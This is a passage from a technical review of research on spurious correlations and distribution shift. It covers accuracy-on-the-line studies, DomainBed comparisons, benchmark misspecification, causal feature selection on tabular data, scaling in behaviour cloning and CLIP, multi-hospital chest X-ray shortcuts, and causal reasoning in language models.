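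Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama after fine-tuning on the generated cases. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the models' ordinary accuracy depends on shortcuts. The lower averages after last-layer retraining also support this interpretation. But the drop could have other causes. The fine-tuning images were artificial, and each contained a feature that suggested a wrong answer, so a model might have learned to distrust obvious answers in general. Qwen gained about ten points on unseen kinds from the original photographs without losing accuracy on ordinary questions, although Llama lost seven points.

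In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set the same size and replaced between 0% and 100% of the ordinary questions with spurious cases. As the proportion of spurious cases rose, both models did better on unseen kinds and worse on ordinary questions. The number of kinds rose with the proportion, so the results don't show which of the two made the difference. Separating their effects would require varying the number of kinds while keeping the proportion fixed.

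## Comparisons of many models on natural shifts

On Colored MNIST, ERM fails in the test environment because the experimenters reversed the colours there. Photographs from a new year or a new hospital may contain no such reversal. To find out whether accuracy and invariance also conflict under natural shifts, researchers train many models on one distribution, measure each model's accuracy on fresh data from that distribution and on data from a shifted one, and plot the two accuracies against each other. The points should slope downward if the most accurate models in distribution rely most on correlations that fail after the shift, and upward if whatever makes a model accurate on one distribution also makes it accurate on the other.

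### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models for such plots, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They put both axes on a probit scale, which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% covers about as much distance as a rise from 50% to 64%. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that a straight line accounts for:

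| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained networks | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

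All these lines slope upward, a pattern now known as "accuracy on the line." The models still lost accuracy under the shifts, but for most of these datasets, in-distribution accuracy predicted the size of the drop almost exactly.

When Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets containing between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10, the models fell on the same line as those trained on the full set. More examples from the same mixture therefore raised accuracy both in distribution and after the shift, but two models with equal accuracy in distribution did about equally well after the shift, regardless of how much data each was trained on.

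Some shifts produced no clear linear relation between accuracy in distribution and accuracy under the shift. Camelyon17 contains images of breast tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that the training set doesn't cover. Among models with 95% accuracy in distribution, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also weakened the relation, giving an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, $R^2$ was 0.93.

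A simple model explains how a line can arise. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud with centre $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The shift replaces $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. The accuracy of a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ depends only on the distance from the centre of a cloud to the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations. Writing $\Phi^{-1}$ for the probit function, this gives

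$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any classifier chosen beforehand, so the last term is close to zero. All classifiers then lie close to one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, an accuracy of 95% in distribution falls to about 87.5% after the shift.

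A spurious feature that reverses is not a random direction, because training has already put weight on it. The last term would therefore be large and negative, especially for the classifiers that rely on the feature most. The explanation works only for shifts unrelated to what the models learned.

### DomainBed and the search for a trade-off

If accuracy in distribution predicts accuracy after a shift, methods designed for shifts have little room to improve on ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested this under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, because earlier comparisons had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Using their testbed, DomainBed, they compared nine methods on seven datasets, each with several environments, under three rules for selecting a trained model. Carefully implemented ERM did as well as the best methods on every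 dataset.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports that its ERM models also had a higher average accuracy than the best published competitor for each dataset. Some margins were small. In Rotated MNIST, where each environment shows the digits at a different angle, ERM reached 95.9% on upright digits and a rival method reached 95.3%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A rule that favours accuracy in the training environments will tend to pick a weak penalty for IRM, which makes IRM behave much like ERM.

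Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on many datasets and varied the architecture and other choices. According to Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), the plots showed four patterns:

- An upward line, for example when networks trained on clip art classified sketches.
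- A vertical line, when networks trained on sketches classified photographs. All did about equally well on sketches but differed widely on photographs.
- A flat line near the bottom, when networks trained on infographics classified quick drawings and none did well.
- No clear trend, when networks trained at one camera trap classified pictures from another.

Wenzel and colleagues reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They advised practitioners who want robust models to concentrate on reducing in-distribution error.

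### How an upward line can contain a trade-off

An upward line across models doesn't rule out a conflict within each model. An illustrative calculation uses two features, each with variance 1. The stable feature has mean $cy$ for label $y$, where $c$ is larger in networks that have learned the feature better. The spurious feature has mean $y$ in training and $-y$ after the shift. The most accurate linear rule in training gives the stable feature weight $c$ and the spurious feature weight 1.

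| $c$ | Both features, in distribution | Both features, after the shift | Stable feature only, either distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 96.4% | 75.6% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 97.7% |

As $c$ rises, the rule that uses both features becomes more accurate on both distributions. A plot of networks that use this rule would slope upward even though the spurious feature has completely reversed. But at every value of $c$, dropping that feature lowers accuracy by 1 to 8 points in distribution and raises it by 7 to 34 points after the shift. The plot would show this only if it included networks that rely on the spurious feature to different degrees.

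Teney and colleagues tried to produce such networks for Camelyon17. They started from ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. For each network, they froze everything except the last layer, retrained that layer by ERM with ten new seeds, and saved the model after each of ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 models.

To widen the range, they also trained last layers in groups of 24 with a loss that discourages the members of a group from relying on the same features. If $h$ is the network's representation of an image $x$ and $g_i$ is the $i$-th classifier on top of it, the loss is

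$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_x \sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ measures how the score for the predicted class responds to each feature. If two classifiers respond to the same features, their gradients point the same way and the product of the gradients is large. Because these classifiers are linear, the gradient is the weight vector for the predicted class, and the penalty pushes the weight vectors apart. Teney and colleagues chose $\lambda = 10$ and groups of 24 because these settings gave a wide range of in-distribution accuracies. They trained 24,000 classifiers this way.

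When they plotted the models from each original network separately, a downward slope appeared in nearly all cases. For the ERM models, the slope was shallow and covered a narrow range, and in some plots it was visible only when enlarged. It was obvious for the more diverse classifiers. In several plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

They then reproduced the earlier null result from the same data by keeping only the ERM models with ten passes of training and putting all ten original networks in one plot. The downward slopes disappeared and a vertical line remained, because the original networks differed from one another much more than retraining changed them.

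### Inverse correlations on other datasets

Teney and colleagues looked for the pattern on five more datasets, this time with standard training methods and without the diversity penalty. They found it on four:

| Dataset | Task | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Predict a paper's category in a later period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Classify birds, worst group | Clear trade-off |
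| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments, worst group | Trade-off when fine-tuning the whole network, minimal when training only the last layer |
| Yearbook portraits | Classify gender in a later period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital records | Predict readmission in a later period | Mostly positive |

The count of four in five overstates the evidence about natural shifts, because the correlation in Waterbirds is artificial and the trade-off on the yearbook portraits was small. The clearest cases are Camelyon17, the arXiv abstracts and the worst groups in CivilComments. The researchers also chose datasets that were already popular for studying such failures, and they say it is difficult to estimate how often inverse correlations occur.

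Other methods can overcome a trade-off seen among the models in a plot. On Camelyon17, methods that build in knowledge about the task have exceeded the highest in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies in these experiments.

### Selecting models by their accuracy in distribution

The usual way to choose among trained models is to keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. If accuracy after the shift falls as this held-out accuracy rises, the rule discards the models that would do best after the shift. A study that selects models this way before plotting the two accuracies can't find the inverse correlation, because the remaining models all have nearly the same held-out accuracy.

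Teney and colleagues criticise two studies on these grounds. One compared modern network architectures with methods designed for distribution shifts and found that the architectures mattered more. But it kept only the models with the best accuracy in distribution and trained them all for the same large number of passes over the data, although robustness often declines during fine-tuning. The other study built a new dataset with planted correlations and reported no correlation between accuracy in and out of distribution, but it had tuned every method to 98–99% accuracy in distribution.

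The same objection applies to the DomainBed results that used this selection rule. But the objection doesn't provide an alternative, because practitioners without data from the new environment can't directly recognise the better model. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable way to identify models with high accuracy after a shift, and recommend tracking performance on several distributions.

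### Whether the benchmarks can detect reliance on spurious features

A model that relies on correlations in its training set loses no accuracy on a test set that preserves them, so the test can't distinguish it from a model that ignores them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks have this defect. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test robustness to spurious correlations but contains no shift that makes those correlations harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

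*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* describes such a condition in words, requiring either that the correlation between the label and the non-causal features reverse after the shift or that those features become much noisier relative to their signal. In the two-feature example with $c = 1$, the correlation does not have to reverse. The rule that uses both features is more accurate than the stable one while the spurious feature's mean stays above about 41% of its training value, and less accurate below that.

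Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the audit that followed, which covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. WILDS is a collection of real-world shifts that includes the satellite images and camera traps above. Many of the datasets showed accuracy on the line and so counted as misspecified. Spurious correlations did matter in CivilComments, which agrees with the trade-off that Teney and colleagues found there.

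The article also describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many images of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube scores well on similar images but can miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. A benchmark would need to include enough of these patients to expose the problem.

Inferring misspecification from accuracy on the line depends on which models are plotted. In the two-feature example, a plot of only the ERM models slopes upward even though the spurious feature reverses and the weakest model falls to chance. An upward line is therefore good evidence of a harmless shift only if some of the plotted models rely much less on spurious features than others.

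Benchmark selection also carries some risk of circularity. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) considers the failure of ERM a necessary property of a valid benchmark. That is reasonable for comparing remedies, since a remedy can be tested only where there is a failure to correct. But datasets chosen because ERM fails on them can't be used to estimate how often ERM fails.

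Averages over a whole test set can also hide failures. Suppose that replacing a model with a more accurate one raises accuracy from 70% to 85% on two fifths of the shifted examples and lowers it from 70% to 65% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 73%, although it fell on most of the examples. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method that searches for groups of examples on which higher accuracy in distribution goes with lower accuracy after the shift. The method found such groups across widely used benchmarks, and some contained over half of the test set.

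A search through enough subsets will find a few with a downward slope by chance. That explanation is less likely here because the groups are large and the examples within each group are similar in meaning. If the result holds up, a benchmark can show accuracy on the line overall but a downward slope in large parts of it.

### Causal features and all features on tabular data

In tables of personal data, unlike in images, a researcher can try to list the stable features, because each column has a name and can be looked up in the medical or social science literature. Nastl and Hardt did this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) for 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural shift between groups of people, places or periods.

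They sorted the columns by their relation to the label. A causal feature almost certainly influences the label, and an influence in the other direction is hard to argue. The wider set of arguably causal features adds those whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or may run both ways. Anti-causal features are effects of the label. For diabetes, the causal features were education, sex, marital status and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also increase weight, and high blood pressure was anti-causal. The sets differed greatly in size:

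| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| College Scorecard | 118 | 34 | 11 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained a range of models, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for shifts. The main comparison included 42,000 models. Within the margin of error, models trained on all features had the highest accuracy both in distribution and out of distribution on all 16 tasks. Models trained on the arguably causal features came next, and those trained on the causal features came last.

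Using only causal features didn't reduce the drop in accuracy either. The drop was significantly smaller with all features on seven tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the models predicted the more common outcome. The models did essentially the same on seven of the 16 tasks, so a small drop can mean that a model wasn't very accurate to begin with.

Five tasks included anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant answer in distribution, and on two tasks they did extremely badly after the shift. Adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy after the shift on all five tasks.

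Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM, REx and three related methods. None of these methods did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, and most results fell between those of the two causal feature sets. Invariant causal prediction found causes on only one of the six tasks where the researchers tried it.

Nastl and Hardt chose each model's settings by in-distribution accuracy, the practice that Teney and colleagues criticise, so they could have missed robust settings within each feature set. This matters less for the comparison between feature sets, because they kept the causal sets even when their in-distribution accuracy was low.

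They also tested whether a few misclassified columns could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features to the arguably causal set one at a time, and drew 500 random subsets of the columns for each task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. All the better subsets left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, and the researchers have no explanation for the finding. However, a cause can have different effects in different places, and they mention evidence that smaller classes improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California.

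### Mild shifts, missing causes or unsuitable tests

These results have several possible explanations. One is that natural shifts are usually smaller than the break-even size, beyond which the stable rule has the lower error. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt also found that causal features gave the best accuracy only under a strong shift. They add that if environments differ only in how they weight the same cases, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This holds if the weights depend only on the inputs (covariate shift). A flexible model that comes close to that classifier should then also perform close to the best possible in a new environment.

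Spurious features can be common even when a shift is mild in this sense. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) estimates that 62% of ImageNet images contain at least one spurious attribute, such as snow behind a polar bear, and finds between 43% and 74% in ten other image datasets. Such attributes do little harm as long as they appear with the same classes in the test set, for example if most polar bears there also stand on snow.

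The misspecification critique has much in common with this account, including the view that the usual test sets leave the spurious correlations largely intact. They differ on what conditions future users will meet. If those conditions resemble the benchmarks, insisting on invariance lowers accuracy. If a hospital starts to screen patients before treatment, the chest tubes disappear, and the benchmark score is little evidence of how well the model will do.

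Benchmark designers also disagree about which shifts a good test should contain. *NICO++* (2023) measures covariate shift and concept shift in common image benchmarks and presents its own dataset as better because it has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift. Salaudeen and colleagues require a test to change the relation between spurious features and the label. The two demands are compatible if concept shift is measured for the whole image, where the animal still determines the label, and the change that Salaudeen and colleagues require is measured for the background alone.

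Another possible explanation for the results on tabular data is that the causal sets were incomplete. The theory guarantees stability only for the full set of direct causes, and five columns out of 7,491 are unlikely to contain every cause of death in a hospital. Other columns may help by standing in for the missing causes. The ranking of the feature sets fits this explanation. On 15 of the 16 tasks, the drop in accuracy with the arguably causal features was indistinguishable from the drop with all features. But the arguably causal set still had no advantage after the shift, so a model with a complete list of causes may only match ERM.

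Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, attribute the DomainBed results to the small number of training environments. They prove that a learner needs many environments to guarantee a small error in a new one, so no method should be expected to beat ERM by much with only a few. On this view, invariance methods would fail even if the benchmarks contained harmful shifts. This is consistent with the thresholds for IRM, which require more environments than spurious features.

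Pretraining complicates all these comparisons. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that most of the common datasets are too small to train a network from scratch, and warns that the pretrained weights used instead can leak information about the test data. If a network was pretrained on many photographs, then training it on sketches and testing it on photographs doesn't test it on a new kind of image. The paper recommends using weights from self-supervised training, which needs no labels, and testing each model on several environments.

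### Recent results for invariance methods

On most of the natural benchmarks above, accuracy fell by a predictable amount and ERM remained among the best methods. Some recent work still assumes that ERM fails. For example, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, says that ERM's performance inevitably collapses once the shortcuts disappear.

Invariance methods don't reliably beat ERM, even where ERM fails. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST when only a little unlabelled data from the new environment is available. Most existing methods did poorly, and some did worse than ERM. Several match the distribution of inputs across environments, which in Waterbirds can align the backgrounds instead of the birds. The paper's own method improved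 on ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Colored MNIST. It used unlabelled examples from the new environment, so the gain doesn't come from invariance across the training environments alone.

The choice of environments can determine the result of such a comparison. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) varies the environments of Colored MNIST. The large gap between the reversed environment and the others remained when another environment with the usual correlation was added to the standard three. The gap nearly closed when a second reversed environment was added, because the training data then included one reversed environment when the other was used for testing.

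Nastl and Hardt argue that proponents of causal methods now need to supply real datasets on which those methods succeed. They suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, where patients don't receive the care that made asthma look protective, and predicting hospital deaths across a change of record-keeping system. Salaudeen and colleagues likewise recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. In each case an identifiable event changes how the data arise, so researchers can work out beforehand which correlations should no longer hold.

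## Experiments that vary the size and make-up of the training set

Most comparisons on natural shifts kept the training set fixed and changed the network or the training method. To see what a larger training set does, researchers have to change the data and keep the network and training method fixed. A recent experiment did this with video games.

### Braking for the obstacle or for the brake light

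Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, study behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning applied to actions. The model learns from recordings of people performing a task, predicting each action from what the person could see. The recordings often contain shortcuts. If a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, the light predicts braking in the next frame very well, so a model may learn to brake when the light is on. Such a model fails when it drives, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

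In the toy version, an observation has five parts: whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from braking at the previous step, and three features of random noise. The right action is to brake exactly when there is an obstacle. The training data contain only correct driving, and obstacles stay in place for several frames, so braking and the brake light usually occur together.

The obstacle determines the action, so a model can ignore the light without losing accuracy. The light is wrong only in frames where an obstacle has just appeared or disappeared. If obstacles and the gaps between them each last ten frames, that is one frame in ten.

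Yue and colleagues measure which feature a model follows by setting the two against each other:

$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, light off}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light on})$$

A model that follows only the light has a negative $c$, and a perfect one has an infinite $c$. If the model brakes with probability 90% in the first case and 10% in the second, $c$ is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

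Every network with a non-linear layer reached an approximately correct rule, and deeper networks reached it faster. Surprisingly, a linear model made no progress, although a linear rule solves the task perfectly. Log loss has no false minima for a linear model, so if that was the training loss, gradient descent with small enough steps should eventually favour the obstacle. The failure may depend on the learning rate or the length of the runs. Each update used a single example, so a longer run means both more examples and more updates, and the toy task can't separate their effects.

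### Game-playing models from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters

For the full-scale test, Yue and colleagues collected more than 8,300 hours of human gameplay from over 40 games, recorded at 20 frames per second. They selected about 500 million frames and trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 6%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of those frames. Each model went through its data repeatedly until it overfitted or stopped improving.

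They measured test loss as the model's perplexity on the keyboard actions, which would be 1 for perfect prediction. For the largest model, the loss on $D$ training frames closely followed

$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}$$

The curve falls from about 1.146 at 30 million frames to 1.129 at 500 million. Halving the distance to the floor of 1.111 takes about 19 times as much data.

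In these recordings, the model receives the player's earlier actions as well as the images, so it can take a shortcut by copying the last action. A player who holds a key for one second repeats the same action for 20 frames, and copying is right for 19 of them. It is wrong when the player reacts to something new on the screen, which is when the action matters most.

The causality score measures how far a model depends on the images instead. Yue and colleagues cut each sequence into chunks of equal length and replace some of the frames, chosen at random, with frames from a different scene in the same game. The record of past actions stays as it was. They then compare the model's predictions at the end of each chunk with and without the swapped frames:

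$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{sequences}}\ \sum_{\text{chunks}} \mathrm{KL}(P,\ P')$$

Here $P$ is the distribution over actions that the model predicts from the original images, $P'$ is its prediction after the swap, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. A model that only copies past actions scores zero.

Yue and colleagues compared the models at the point in training where each had its lowest test loss. The score generally rose with model size and the number of frames, except at about 30 million frames, the smallest dataset. The counting model predicts this, since more frames contain more moments at which copying fails.

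However, the score measures how sensitive a model is to images, not how accurate it is under a distribution shift. A model can score well by relying on a spurious feature in the image. For example, a model that relied on a brake light on the screen would change its output when someone swapped the frames.

The score also depends on confidence. Suppose two models both switch from one key to another when the frames change. One gives its most likely key a probability of 70% each time and the other 99%. The divergence is 0.34 for the first and 4.5 for the second, although they press the same keys. Networks usually become more confident as they overfit, which may be why the score kept rising after the test loss started to get worse. At some points in training, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 million frames had a higher score than the same model trained on 500 million.

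The paper also reports how well the models play in two simple games that the researchers built themselves, with three runs per model:

| Model | Layers | Seconds per hovercraft lap (lower is better) | Hits made minus hits taken in a shooting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 20 | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 9 | 44 | 28 |
| 1.2 billion | 22 | 37 | 37 |

The 600-million-parameter model has fewer layers than the smallest one, so comparing these models doesn't test the toy result about depth. The two deeper models had the faster laps, but with three runs each that could be chance. In blind comparisons of recorded play in four commercial games, the evaluators, who were the paper's authors, preferred the largest model. Both simple games were in the training data, and all these comparisons vary the model's size but not its dataset, so none of them shows whether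 more data makes a model play better under changed conditions.

In one further experiment, Yue and colleagues did add data. They trained a model to infer players' actions from video and used it to label a collection about ten times as large as their own. They trained a 600-million-parameter model on those labels and then on the real ones. Compared with the model trained without the extra video, it had a substantially lower test loss and faster laps (38 seconds against 44), but a lower shooting score (24 against 28), and evaluators had no significant preference for it. The researchers suspect that the unrelated video taught it movements from other games.

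The paper concludes that scale "may be" one approach to problems of causality in behaviour cloning. On their project page, Yue and colleagues call it a "practical, robust solution". The experiments support the weaker claim, and only for one shortcut, copying past actions.

### Size and source of the data in CLIP

For images, the main evidence about scale comes from studies of CLIP published in 2022. OpenAI trained CLIP to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. Users can then classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow". Most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set made in the same way as the original, while CLIP lost 6.

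Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy after a shift lies above the line that ordinary ImageNet models follow:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

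where $\beta$ is the fitted line. A model that is simply better at everything moves along the line and has an effective robustness of zero.

To test whether training on captions makes models more robust, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one set of models on the images with this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both sets had roughly the same accuracy on test sets drawn from other distributions, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP.

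A reverse experiment used about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs from the YFCC collection. A network was trained on the images without any text, then fine-tuned on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness. Changing the prompts or the version of the image-matching loss made little difference, which left the source of the images as the main cause of the robustness.

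Fang and colleagues didn't vary the number of images in CLIP's own training set. They ruled out size as the explanation by citing earlier studies, including Miller and colleagues', in which models trained on random subsets stayed on the same line. They also describe CLIP's data as more "diverse", but their experiments compare collections and don't measure diversity. Flickr photographs differ from ImageNet in many ways, and any of these differences could be responsible.

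*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six collections of captioned images from the web, each with 5 to 15 million examples. No collection was best on every test. Models trained on pictures from Shutterstock, a stock-image site, were the most accurate on sketches. Models trained on RedCaps, which comes from Reddit, had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and places. On ImageNetV2, all six collections produced the same line.

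They then mixed two collections, YFCC and LAION, which comes from a general crawl of the web:

| Training data | Line on the shifted test sets |
|---|---|
| 15 million from YFCC | Lower |
| 15 million from LAION | Higher |
| 7.5 million from each | Between the two |
| 15 million from each | Almost the same as for 7.5 million from each |

Changing the proportions of the two sources moved the line smoothly from one source's line to the other's, but doubling the data at fixed proportions did not move it. Adding the worse source to the better one therefore lowers effective robustness. The added images may still raise accuracy on both kinds of test, since effective robustness excludes gains from moving along the line.

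### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Adding a data source can also create a spurious correlation that neither source had alone. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, combined four large collections of chest X-rays. For each of nine diagnostic labels, they trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on those plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on four groups (patients with and without the condition at each hospital) and recorded the accuracy in the worst group.

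The second hospital was always one of the two hospitals in the test set, so adding its data made the training set more like the test set. Even so, worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of 108 cases (43%). With the total number of images held equal, it fell in 51% of cases, so part of the benefit in the other cases came from having more images.

Compton and colleagues attribute the losses to differences in how common each disease is. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. Knowing which hospital an image came from helps predict disease in the combined data, but not within a single hospital. Networks trained to detect disease often represented the hospital so clearly that one could use their representations to distinguish even hospitals absent from their training data.

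A network that uses the hospital as a shortcut should do better on ill patients from hospitals where the disease is common and healthy patients from hospitals where it is rare, and worse on the other two groups. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 cases. In 44 of the 47, the network did worst on one of the two groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The damage depends on the measure used. Suppose an X-ray looks 20 times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without. A patient with this X-ray then has a 59% probability of pneumonia at the first hospital, where 6.8% of patients have the disease, and a 21% probability at the second, where 1.3% do. A model trained only on the first hospital would call the patient ill in both cases. A model trained on both hospitals can infer the hospital from the image, much as a model in the ice cream argument infers the weather. It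 would call the patient at the second hospital healthy. That raises average accuracy as long as the disease stays rare there, but the model misses more of the patients who are ill. In line with this, Compton and colleagues found that the added data did harm more often when the second hospital had a smaller proportion of ill patients.

Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart but seldom helped with pneumonia, which is harder to see. Median worst-group accuracy was poor for both, at 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia. Discarding images until the disease was equally common in both hospitals' data often helped, but sometimes the balanced data gave a lower worst-group accuracy than either the single hospital's data or the full data from both.

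### Language models and causal questions

Word order in training text can give a model a shortcut. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, fine-tuned Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, on sentences about made-up events, such as "event1 preceded event2", and then tested which event it took to be the cause. When the training sentences always named the earlier event first, the model learned the order of the words. It identified 93% of the causal links if the test statement named the events in the same order and 2% if it named them in the opposite order.

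Adding sentences with the order reversed supplies exceptions to this shortcut, and changing 10% of the data was enough to weaken it. The model then relied on another shortcut, treating whatever happened earlier as the cause. Larger versions of Llama 2 were no better at inferring causes from statements about what would have happened otherwise. These models are old, but this sequence of results matters for any training set because exceptions to one shortcut don't provide exceptions to the next.

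More data does help with a different task, working out the consequences of a causal model that someone has written down. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write small simulators, which were computer programs with up to ten variables. Running a program gives the correct answer to questions such as what would change if one variable had a different value. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on its own correct solutions, using 5, 15, 45 or 135 questions of each type for every version of a simulator. Accuracy rose with the number of questions.

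With the most training, the model answered 39.2% of questions correctly on new simulators with nonsense variable names, up from 14.7% before fine-tuning. On simulators about medicine, a subject absent from the fine-tuning data, its score rose from 18.3% to 31.1%. GPT-5.5, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 44.7% on the first set and 60.9% on the second. Every question gives the model the complete causal rules, so it never has to find out which features are stable. Astorga and colleagues say that the results don't guarantee that a model has acquired invariant causal mechanisms.

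*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tests a harder case, in which the model has to infer the direction of an effect from data. In each artificial world, raising $X$ raises $Y$, but a hidden variable makes the two negatively correlated. A small language model reads a few records from such a world and predicts what $Y$ would be if $X$ were set to each of several values. Some records are observations, and others show the result of an intervention on $X$.

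Xun first raised the share of interventional examples in training from 0 to 100% while the model still read only observations. The size of the predicted effect grew, but its direction did not become more accurate. Next, Xun trained models that read different kinds of record and tested them on 50 worlds:

| Parameters | Records the model reads | Correct direction | No clear effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
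| 26 million | Observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| 26 million | Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| 26 million | Interventions | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.93 billion | Both kinds | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| 0.93 billion | Interventions | 14 | 33 | 3 |

The larger model trained on both kinds of data gave usable answers for only 44 worlds and reversed the direction in 14 of them. The larger model trained on interventions reversed it in 3 of 50, but it found no clear effect in 33 of those worlds, so it could have reversed the direction in only 17. Among clear answers, the share reversed did not fall with size for either type of training. It was 51% for the small model and 54% for the large one when they were trained on both kinds of data, and 9% and 18% when they were trained on interventions.

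The smaller model could have used the interventions. When Xun deleted the observations from its input, without retraining it, the model got the direction right in 7 of the 9 worlds that produced usable answers. Doubling the number of interventional records while leaving the observations in place didn't help. Few pairs of variables in the training worlds had a hidden common cause, so following the correlation usually gave the right answer and was a reasonable strategy to learn.

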